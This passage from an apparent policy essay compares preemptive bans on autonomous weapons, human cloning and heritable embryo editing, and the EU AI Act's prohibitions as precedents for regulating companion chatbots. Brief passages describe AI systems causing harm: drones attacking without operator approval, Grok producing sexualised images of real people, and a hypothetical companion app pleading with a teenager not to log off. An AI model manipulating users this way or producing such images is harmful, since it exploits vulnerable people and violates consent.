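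The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, gives more detail on the positions of Russia, India and China. Russia saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful and that each state should choose its own form of human control. India worried about stigmatising new technology and impeding legitimate research. China's position was less clear, because it committed itself to very little beyond supporting the development of rules within the CCW and seeking a mandate acceptable to everyone.

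The argument that existing law is enough is partly right. An army that sends a drone to kill whoever it finds in a market is already committing a war crime. But the existing rules do not specify whether a person must approve each attack or how long a weapon may search on its own, which are the questions in dispute. General principles had also failed to settle whether blinding lasers were legal.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after talks there disappointed them. Løvold concludes that they now have to. Russia, India and South Korea have warned against splitting the discussion between forums, and so has South Africa, which wants binding rules. A separate treaty would be quicker to write and could stigmatize the weapons, but it would not bind countries that stayed out. Members can also leave when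 they feel threatened. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began withdrawing from the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

### Weapons already in use

Some autonomous weapons are much older than the campaign. The American Phalanx gun has defended ships since 1980 and can detect, track and shoot at missiles automatically. Israel's Harpy, from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it without anyone approving that particular target. The Harpy would probably count as autonomous under the wording the expert group agreed on in 2026, so it was already too late for a preemptive ban on the whole category when the talks began.

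Campaigners were more concerned about weapons that search for and attack people and vehicles on a crowded battlefield. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating soldiers in 2020. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any drone had chosen a human target on its own, although many headlines suggested that one had.

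The war in Ukraine has given both armies a strong reason to want autonomy, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last seconds before impact. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that software that takes over for the final approach had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. A pilot usually still picks the target in these attacks.

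Some weapons are reportedly more autonomous. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drones had, on a small scale, carried out attacks without an operator. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Neither source is independent, because Saker was selling drones and Ukraine was at war with Russia. But their claims are consistent with the "growing reports" of battlefield use that Human Rights Watch mentioned in September 2026.

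A ban on this newer kind of weapon would have been preemptive in 2013. That probably ceased to be true between 2020, when the Kargu-2 appeared in Libya, and 2023, when Saker described its attacks. In Renic's terms, these weapons are new and now in limited use, but their use may not stay limited for long.

American policy has also changed. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January 2026 memo on AI apparently dropped this requirement while pressing for faster adoption. In June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive, but the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and in February the defense secretary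 ordered that it be designated a supply-chain risk.

### Whether the laser ban is a useful model

Human Rights Watch argued in its 2015 report *Precedent for Preemption* that a ban on autonomous weapons should follow the precedent of the ban on blinding lasers. Both weapons offended the public conscience before they were in general use, and both seemed likely to spread quickly. The laser protocol also prohibited one kind of laser without restricting rangefinders, so a new protocol could presumably exempt unarmed robots and weapons that a person controls.

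Critics of the comparison with blinding lasers argue first that autonomy has more military value. Armies gave up blinding lasers easily because they did not need them. Autonomy helps a drone keep working when its signal is jammed, lets one soldier manage many weapons, and allows a weapon to react faster than a person can. Autonomous weapons would probably be hard to regulate by the criteria Watts uses to judge which weapons can be regulated.

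Supporters can reply that states have given up useful weapons before, such as chemical weapons, and that they need not give up all autonomy. A protocol could prohibit autonomous attacks on people but still let armies use autonomous weapons to shoot down missiles or hunt tanks. This would still ban a design feature, while allowing the uses that are easiest to defend. However, armies would lose a useful capability, since soldiers on foot are a common target for drones in Ukraine, and weapons that hunt tanks would still kill the crews.

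Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, raise a different difficulty in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), which compares the campaign with earlier ones against lasers and landmines. Autonomy is harder to picture than a blinding laser because it is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a ship or a missile, with no characteristic shape. They suggest that campaigners should focus less on defining a forbidden weapon and more on establishing a general duty to keep people in control of force. The expert group's draft partly did this with its limits on time, area and number of attacks. The drawback is that "control" then becomes as ambiguous as "autonomous weapon" was.

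Rosert and Sauer also think campaigners rely too much on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Better software could eventually make that claim false, just as steerable airships undermined the objection to bombing from balloons. The objection that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity would still apply however accurate the machine became. But it persuades only people who already share the moral view, and a government may answer that being killed by an inaccurate human is no more dignified.

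Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers but argues that the differences make a ban more urgent, because autonomy could change warfare far more. This is a good argument for wanting a ban, but it does not make one more feasible, and armies want these weapons for the same qualities that could transform warfare.

The most useful lesson from 1995 may be that the laser ban became possible only when the Pentagon changed its position, partly because it feared other armies' lasers. Cheap autonomous drones threaten expensive American tanks and ships, so the same fear could return. So far, the Pentagon has responded by trying to adopt AI faster than its rivals.

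### Checking for a person's approval

If inspectors could examine one of the tank-hunting drones, they would find the camera, the computer, the explosive and a radio. The radio would prove that a pilot can communicate with the drone, but not that the drone has to wait for a reply.

In one version of the software, the drone sends a picture to the pilot and attacks only after receiving a command. In another, it attacks as soon as the program is, for example, 90 percent confident that an object is a tank. The two versions could differ by a single setting. A drone with no radio would be more suspicious, but a person might still have picked its target before launch.

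Inspectors would therefore have to read the software, which states regard as secret. Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the expert group's report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Even with access to the code, inspectors would need to confirm that every drone was running the same program, and the army could still update it after they left.

The capability wording reduces this problem slightly. If a drone counts as autonomous whenever it *can* attack without approval, a state cannot avoid the rules by promising to leave the setting off. But a software update can add the capability as well as switch it on, so almost any drone with a camera and a good enough computer might be one update away from meeting the definition.

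Looking for evidence after an attack may be more practical. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a record of each strike, including the images the operator saw and the commands that followed. Armies would keep these records secret but give an international body a short code calculated from each one. If someone later alleged a violation, investigators could ask for the record and recalculate the code. A mismatch would show that somebody had altered the record.

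This would make it hard to claim falsely afterwards that a human had made the decision. It would not reveal a strike that the army never recorded, so investigators would still need wreckage, witnesses or intercepted signals to know which records to request. States would also have to accept some form of traceability, which the United States and Russia had just removed from the text.

Armies mostly obeyed the laser protocol without inspections because they had little reason to cheat. Under a ban on autonomous weapons, an army that suspects its enemy of cheating could lose a battle by continuing to wait for human approval.

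Even an accurate log might show very little about how much judgement people used. According to IANS's summary of Washington Post reporting, an Anthropic chatbot helped American forces find nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. At that rate, a large staff could examine each target properly, while a single tired officer could only keep pressing "approve", and the log would look much the same in both cases.

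## Bans on human cloning and heritable embryo editing

Bans on human cloning and heritable embryo editing are closer precedents for a chatbot ban than any weapons ban, because private clinics could sell these procedures and some people would want to buy them. Many governments prohibited both procedures before anyone had carried them out. Nobody has verifiably cloned a person since, but in 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of two gene-edited babies.

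Reproductive cloning produces a child with the same nuclear genes as another person. In nuclear transfer, a technician replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of one of that person's body cells, and a doctor places the resulting embryo in a womb. Cloning for research, or therapeutic cloning, starts the same way, but scientists take stem cells from the embryo after a few days, which destroys it. Heritable editing changes the DNA of sperm, an egg or an embryo used to start a pregnancy, so the child can pass the change on. Ordinary gene therapy alters cells such as those in the patient's blood or liver, and the patient's children do not inherit the change.

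### The bans that followed Dolly

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's udder cell. Germany had already made human cloning a crime in 1990, but most countries had no law on it. Less than a year after the announcement, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 40 member states, opened a treaty on human cloning for signature.

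The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another". The word "seeking" makes the ban depend on the purpose of the intervention. The protocol defines "genetically identical" as having the same nuclear gene set. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) says that "nuclear" excludes the genes in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Without that exclusion, a clinic could have argued that its clone was not genetically identical to anyone, because a clone normally gets its mitochondrial genes from the egg donor.

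A clinic could still try to escape the definition by editing a gene while cloning someone. The protocol's parent convention, agreed in 1997, mostly closes this gap because Article 13 forbids interventions that aim to change the genes of a person's descendants.

The protocol neither permits nor bans cloning cells for research, and it lets each country define "human being". A government that considers an embryo a human being can therefore read the ban more broadly than one that does not. The protocol came into force in March 2001.

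Britain did not sign. Laurance, health editor of *The Independent*, quoted a health department spokeswoman who said that British law already prohibited reproductive cloning. The High Court disagreed in November 2001, because a 1990 law defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation and the method used to create Dolly involves none. Parliament passed a new act in less than three weeks, making it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Higher courts later decided that the 1990 law had covered cloned embryos. The new act was still better drafted, because it prohibited one observable step regardless of the cloning technique.

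California banned reproductive cloning for five years in 1997 and made the ban permanent in 2002. Like the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, this one began with a five-year limit, but Californian clinics had no valuable cloning business to protect when it came up for renewal. The U.S. House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban all human cloning, including for research, but the Senate passed neither bill. Congress also never enacted a narrower ban on reproductive cloning alone.

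### The failure of the UN treaty

The same dispute ended the attempt at a worldwide treaty, which France and Germany proposed at the United Nations in 2001. They limited their proposal to reproductive cloning because they knew that a ban on research cloning could not win consensus, according to the *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) by the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that campaigns against heritable genetic modification.

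Almost all of the UN's 191 members wanted to ban cloning human beings, CBS News reported. But Costa Rica, the United States and about 50 other countries insisted on banning the cloning of embryos for research too. Costa Rica's foreign minister said his country could not accept creating embryos in order to destroy them (United Nations, 2004). A total ban would also have been easier to police, since a laboratory allowed to clone embryos for research has to be trusted not to pass one to a fertility clinic.

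Belgium and 13 other countries, including Britain, China and Japan, offered a compromise. According to UN News (2003), their draft proposed banning reproductive cloning and letting each state ban, suspend or regulate other kinds of cloning.

In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Islamic countries, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records that the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. France, Germany, Belgium and Britain all voted for the delay, presumably because they preferred no treaty to a total ban. The General Assembly later shortened the delay to a year, but the two sides came no closer to agreement, and in November 2004 Italy proposed a non-binding declaration instead of a treaty.

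The declaration calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. This could mean that all cloning is incompatible with them or that only some is. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) shows how differently governments read it. Russia voted in favour while hoping that states would still allow therapeutic cloning. Britain voted against because others could read the text as a total ban, and said its own research would continue. Canada also voted against the declaration, although it prohibited every form of cloning at home. Belgium's proposal to replace the paragraph on cloning failed by three votes.

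The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Germany voted for it and France against, although they had started the process together.

Singapore's delegate complained that countries opposed to medical research had hijacked a unanimous concern about reproductive cloning. This describes the result fairly, since most governments would have lost nothing by banning cloned babies, but the wider ban would have required some of them to give up research they already permitted. It is less fair to the supporters of a total ban, who objected to the destruction of embryos in its own right and thought a narrower treaty would amount to permission. Their definition was too broad only if the aim was just to prevent cloned babies. The European protocol had avoided this dispute by leaving research to other rules, and the UN might have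 done the same if Costa Rica's side had been willing to accept a ban on reproductive cloning alone.

Sponsors of a chatbot bill could make the same mistake. A bill that stops companion chatbots from declaring love to children may have wide support, but it may have much less if it also forbids a warm tone in every AI assistant.

### How many countries prohibit heritable editing

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) provides the best count of national policies. It draws on 126 policy documents from 106 countries, including statutes, regulations, guidelines, professional codes and treaties. It classifies each country's position separately on editing embryos in the laboratory and on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

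| Position | Starting a pregnancy | Laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No relevant policy found | 28 | 66 |

The Center for Genetics and Society stresses in *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* that 96 percent of the countries with a relevant policy prohibit heritable editing. The figure is correct, but it falls to 71 percent of all the countries surveyed, and the survey did not cover nearly half the world's countries. A company looking for somewhere to open a clinic would be most interested in the countries that the 96 percent figure leaves out. Two of the survey's four researchers worked for the Center, but they published the excerpts behind each classification so that others could check them.

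The prohibitions also differ in strength. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes an older survey of 39 countries that found 25 bans in legislation and four, including China's, in guidelines. Guidelines are easier to change and harder to enforce than legislation.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable their embryos' CCR5 gene, which HIV usually needs to enter cells. Fertility clinics could already wash an infected father's sperm to prevent him from passing on the virus, so the children had little to gain from the edit. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) notes that there is no proof the edit protected them.

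Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found the project in a public Chinese clinical trial register and reported it on 25 November 2018. Within days, He Jiankui told a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong that twin girls had been born and another woman was pregnant. Chinese investigators later said that he had forged an ethics approval and sent other men to take blood tests in place of the fathers, whose infection disqualified them from fertility treatment.

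In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. KQED notes that the charge was practising medicine illegally, because China's 2003 guidelines prohibited the experiment but set no criminal penalty. Since March 2021, China's criminal code has covered implanting edited or cloned human embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Foong (2025) reported in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that He Jiankui was out of prison and editing genes again, without government support.

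Scientists condemned the experiment but did not agree to rule out others. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the summit's organisers considered clinical trials too risky for now but called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. Several prominent scientists, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, responded by calling for a moratorium.

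### New companies and new rules, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. They repeated the call that November in the ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) because companies were now trying to make the practice seem normal.

Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, had announced one of these companies in August. NPR (2025) called it the first to say publicly that it planned to work towards gene-edited babies. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025), in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase were backing another, Preventive. Tie's company closed in March 2026 after its founders quarrelled, and she started Origin Genomics. Stein (2026), in *This startup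 wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*, reported that Origin Genomics was testing its technology on cells in New York.

The technology has also improved. Base editing changes a letter of DNA without cutting both strands, so less can go wrong. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reported in June that researchers had used this technique on human embryos. But an edit may still reach only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can safely remove only a few for testing, so the remaining cells may not be correct even if all the tested ones are.

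The medical need for heritable editing is small because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disorder can have several embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples whose embryos would all inherit one of 19 disorders, though thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa may be in this position because of sickle cell disease. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that the only real use for heritable editing was enhancement, such as taller or smarter children. Nobody knows how to make a child smarter by editing, because intelligence depends on many genes that each have a tiny effect, but a company could probably find customers before solving that problem.

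Since 2015 Congress has used its annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Tie has suggested relying on state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. This seems unlikely to work, because such laws generally require a treatment to have passed a first safety trial, and the FDA cannot authorise such a trial.

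South Africa came closest to relaxing its rules. Its national ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected. A public dialogue in October 2026 reached no decision. The country's health act prohibits reproductive cloning, but lawyers disagree about whether that prohibition covers heritable editing. Donrich Thaldar, a law professor, argued at the dialogue that the constitution protects reproductive choices, so the state would have to justify any restriction.

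There is still no worldwide treaty. In October 2026, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for standards with credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026).

### Why there is no verified human clone

In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl. It never let independent scientists test her DNA. Other doctors made similar claims in those years, also without evidence.

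Technical obstacles are probably the main reason nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by a similar method. Using cells from adults, they placed 181 embryos in 42 surrogate mothers, which led to two live births, but both infants soon died. Using cells from a fetus, they got two surviving monkeys from 79 embryos, but most people who wanted a clone would want a copy of somebody already born. A clinic would have to find dozens of women willing to risk miscarriages and the deaths of newborns. Scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, so the first step, making a cloned embryo, works with human cells.

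Demand for human cloning is weak. Infertile couples can usually use donated eggs or sperm, which are safer and cheaper. Still, some bereaved parents might want to clone a dead child, and pet owners already pay about $50,000 to clone a dog. Companion chatbots have a much larger market, and their makers do not need to solve a hard biological problem first.

The effect of the law is harder to isolate, because countries banned cloning while it was still too dangerous for any reputable clinic to offer. The United States had no federal ban, and nobody produced a human clone there either, although the FDA claimed authority over the procedure. Embryo editing is a better test because it was much easier than cloning. He Jiankui did it about six years after CRISPR became available, despite the guidelines. Nobody has verified a birth from an edited embryo outside his experiment, even though the tools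 have improved. His imprisonment and the stricter laws that followed may well have helped prevent one, but the remaining danger to the child would also deter most doctors.

### Clinics, licences and births

Professional licensing lets a government enforce these bans in several ways before resorting to a criminal trial. A doctor who starts a forbidden pregnancy can lose the right to practise, and a clinic can lose the permit it needs for its other work. Regulators can also inspect the clinic's records and count its embryos. Many people could report a violation, because the procedure requires an embryologist, an egg donor or patient, and usually a hospital for the birth.

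He Jiankui used forged papers to get past these controls, so licensing did not prevent his experiment. But it made him easier to punish, because prosecutors could charge him with unlicensed medical practice without needing a specific law on embryo editing.

Once a child is born, investigators can also test the child's DNA if the family cooperates. A clone's nuclear DNA would match that of the person copied, apart from a few mutations. An edited child might carry a change that neither parent has, but a single-letter change could also be a natural mutation, and investigators would need the clinic's records to tell the difference. Because the child would already exist by then, the law could punish the clinic but could not undo the result.

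Software developers need no professional licence, and a company can remove a forbidden feature before an inspector arrives. But a chatbot, unlike a child's genes, can be changed if a court orders it.

Licensing works less well across borders. Mitochondrial replacement, or three-person IVF, combines the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor egg's mitochondria. Britain allows it only under licence from its fertility regulator. Scientific American's *First U.K. Children Are Born Using DNA from Three ‘Parents’* reports that the regulator had confirmed fewer than five births by April 2023. American clinics need the FDA's permission to offer the procedure. *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* (Macintosh, 2026) argues that this barrier harms infertile patients.

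The New York doctor John Zhang had performed the procedure in Mexico, and the child was born in 2016. The FDA ordered him to stop promoting it in 2017, and he took down his company's website and agreed to comply, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*. But by November 2026 fertility businesses in countries without regulation were routinely offering the technique, according to a STAT investigation summarised by the Center for Genetics and Society. Patients have to travel for this treatment, but a user could reach a foreign companion app from home.

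## The European Union's ban on emotion recognition at work and school

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, applies to any company that offers an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited using AI to infer the emotions of workers and students. Of the Act's bans, this is the most relevant to emotional chatbots, but it does not cover AI that expresses emotions.

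### The list in Article 5

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Most have no new obligations, some must tell people that they are dealing with AI, and "high-risk" systems must meet requirements on matters such as data and documentation. Article 5 is for practices that legislators considered unacceptable. The original list had eight, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), written by the EU's executive body:

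- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same likelihood of harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did
- predicting that somebody will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
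- building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions
- using biometric data to work out someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people at a distance in public places, in real time, for law enforcement, with some exceptions

For most of these practices, the Act forbids selling the system, putting it into service or using it. Research and development remain lawful, so a university may still study how well software infers emotions from faces.

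### What counts as inferring an emotion

The sixth item prohibits AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The guidelines interpret "emotions" broadly to include intentions. Pain and fatigue do not count, because the Act treats them as physical states. Concluding from a smile that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but only noticing the smile does not.

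The wording of the ban does not mention biometric data. However, the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data, which means data about physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face, a voice, a heartbeat or a way of typing. In its guidelines, the Commission argues that the ban should also be limited to biometric data, for consistency. This is a reasonable reading, but the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and it could decide that the ban covers written text.

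"Workplace" includes job interviews, volunteering and self-employment. "Education" runs from schools to vocational and continuing training, online or in person. An adult may use an emotion-reading language app at home, but a school may not require its students to use it.

The guidelines keep the exceptions narrow. Therapeutic uses must use certified medical devices, and "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may use the technology to help an autistic employee understand colleagues, but may not use it to look for burnout or monitor general stress. Measuring stress is allowed if the stress would create a specific danger, for example when someone is handling hazardous chemicals.

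### A mood camera, a message scanner and a fatigue monitor

If a supermarket installed a camera system that scored each cashier's happiness, the Act would prohibit it, because the system would infer emotions from faces at a workplace without a medical or safety reason. Calling the score "attitude" would not make the system lawful. The supermarket could lawfully use it on customers, though, because this ban protects only workers and students.

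The manufacturer might then change the software so that it only counts smiles. The guidelines say that a broadcaster may track how often its presenters smile at the camera, so a smile counter for cashiers seems lawful too. If the manager decides that a cashier with a low count is unhappy, the manager has inferred the emotion, not the software. A regulator could reply that smiles fall under the ban once someone uses them to infer emotions. But the cashiers would feel much the same pressure to smile either way.

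The second product scans employees' chat messages and labels each one cheerful, frustrated or angry. This is lawful under the guidelines, because written words are not biometric data. If the tool also measures employees' typing rhythm, the Act prohibits it. The Act also prohibits a tool that infers emotions from voices and faces in the team's video calls, even if its purpose is to prevent conflict. Analysing only a transcript would presumably be allowed.

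These distinctions make little difference to the employee, whose manager learns the same thing in each case. They also leave out written messages, which may be the more useful source of information because language models are good at judging tone. Data protection law still applies to software that scans messages, but the ban probably does not.

The third product watches a lorry driver's face for signs of tiredness and suggests a break. Fatigue is not an emotion under the Act, so the ban does not cover the monitor. If the manufacturer added a feature that detects anger, the employer would need the safety exception and would have to show that the feature was necessary to protect life or health and that nothing less intrusive would work. The employer could not then use the readings in the driver's annual review.

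### Where the ban came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this ban (Global Workplace Law and Policy, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025). The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have prohibited emotion recognition at work, in education, in policing and at borders. The final Act kept the ban only for work and education. Its preamble gives the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and students, as one reason for the ban.

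The preamble also expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology, citing its limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The guidelines cite a 2019 review of research on facial expressions in which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues used the same terms. Reliability is limited because angry people often do not scowl, and specificity is lacking because people also scowl when concentrating. Generalisability is limited because findings from one culture or situation may not hold in another.

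This is good evidence against a camera that claims to read happiness from a smile. It is weaker evidence against systems that combine a face with a voice, a heartbeat and the context, and such systems may improve. The argument about power and privacy applies even to accurate systems, since a camera that read cashiers' feelings correctly would be more intrusive than one that misread them.

Some employers were already monitoring their workers' emotions, so the ban was not strictly preemptive. The guidelines mention call centres, recruitment and headsets that measure brain activity. But the technology was probably still in limited use, and employers had less at stake than the makers of companion chatbots do, because few businesses depend on knowing how their staff feel.

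### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the bans. The Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. A national authority would therefore usually deal with the supermarket's camera, while the AI Office would deal with a chatbot from one of the large AI companies.

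The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the enforcement rules for Article 5 would apply only from 2 August 2026, 18 months after the bans took effect. In May 2026 governments were still choosing their national authorities. By early December the rules had applied for only four months, too short a time to judge whether the ban works.

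Compliance with the ban should be easier to check than compliance with a weapons ban. An employer who collects mood scores has to show them to somebody, and employees who object can complain. The AI Office can also enter the premises of companies it supervises, examine their records and order them to explain their systems.

### Too vague, or too narrow

Businesses' main complaint is that they can't tell what the ban covers. *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act?*, a guide by Santalu, a lawyer who advises companies on biometrics, examined the ambiguities in the definition before the ban took effect. Official guidance was slow to arrive. The Dutch data protection authority was still asking the public for input on the ban in October 2024, according to EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA re Emotion Recognition* (2024). The Commission published its guidelines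 on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply, and they were not available in all EU languages until late July, according to *Prohibited practices*, a web page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The complaint is partly justified. The guidelines answer many practical questions, but some of their answers are hard to find in the Act. For example, they let a call centre use emotion recognition to train its staff, provided the results do not reach the personnel department or affect anyone's job, although Article 5 contains no exception for training. It is also unclear how much responsibility a manufacturer has for a camera that works equally well on shoppers and cashiers. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that, at the point of sale, the ability to infer emotions may be enough to meet that part of the definition.

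Digital rights groups object that the ban leaves out policing and borders. The Act treats emotion recognition there as high-risk, not prohibited, and a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, Amnesty International, Access Now and others criticised this delay for leaving people unprotected in areas that include policing and migration. They also complained that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits.

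The campaigners are right that the Act's own reasons do not support this omission. If the science is too weak to justify using emotion recognition on a cashier, it is also too weak to justify using it on an asylum seeker, who has less power and more to lose. A government could answer that detecting an imminent attack is more important than detecting a bored employee, but that would matter only if the technology worked.

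### Why the Act permits chatbots that express emotion

Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer emotions, so it does not stop a chatbot from expressing them by telling a user "I missed you," even at work. Most people use companion chatbots at home, where companies are also allowed to infer users' emotions. A companion that detects sadness in a user's voice is a high-risk system, and the Act requires transparency about what it does. If it detects sadness only in typed messages, it is not an emotion recognition system under the Act, because it uses no biometric data.

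The drafters were mostly concerned with surveillance, scoring and control. China's 2026 rules, by contrast, are specifically about humanlike companions.

The bans on manipulation and exploitation could still apply to a companion chatbot. If an app pleaded with a 15-year-old not to log off and the teenager stayed up most of the night, a regulator using the manipulation ban would have to show that the app used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, that this distorted the teenager's behaviour, and that it caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The exploitation ban may be easier to use, because the regulator would have to show that the app exploited a vulnerability due to age, but not that it used a manipulative technique. Both bans apply only if significant harm occurred or was reasonably likely, so they work partly as effect thresholds.

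A lonely adult has less protection. The second ban covers vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, and loneliness does not obviously qualify. The guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion, as well as manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. An app that makes thousands of people slightly more attached to it than they would like may therefore be legal. But the harm only has to be reasonably likely, so a regulator can act before anyone suffers it, which it could not do under a pure effect threshold.

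Article 50 also requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the Commission's final guidelines require this notice at the first interaction at the latest. A companion app can comply by saying that it is an AI, then declare its love for the user in the next message. The notice does not stop users from becoming attached, and many users of companion apps know from the start that the companion is artificial.

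### The ban on sexual images, added in 2026

In January 2026, users of the social network X were making sexual images of real people with its chatbot, Grok. Euronews (2026) reported about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children. That month 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on such "nudification" apps under the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026).

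When the Commission consulted governments in May 2025, most saw no need to add anything to Article 5. Finland still had doubts in early 2026, warning in comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026) that new prohibitions would make the rules less predictable. But the EU was already negotiating an amending law, mainly to delay and simplify parts of the Act, and legislators added the ban to it.

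*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026, bringing the total to ten. The first covers AI that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without the person's explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material.

Many image generators can make such pictures even though their developers built them for something else. The regulation deals with this dual-use problem by setting different conditions for companies and users:

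- A company may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material.
- A company may not sell any other system if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, requires no significant technical modification, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.
- A person or organisation covered by the Act breaks the ban on use only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

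The regulation says that developers may still build the technical capability. Cartoonish pictures and genuine medical uses also remain lawful.

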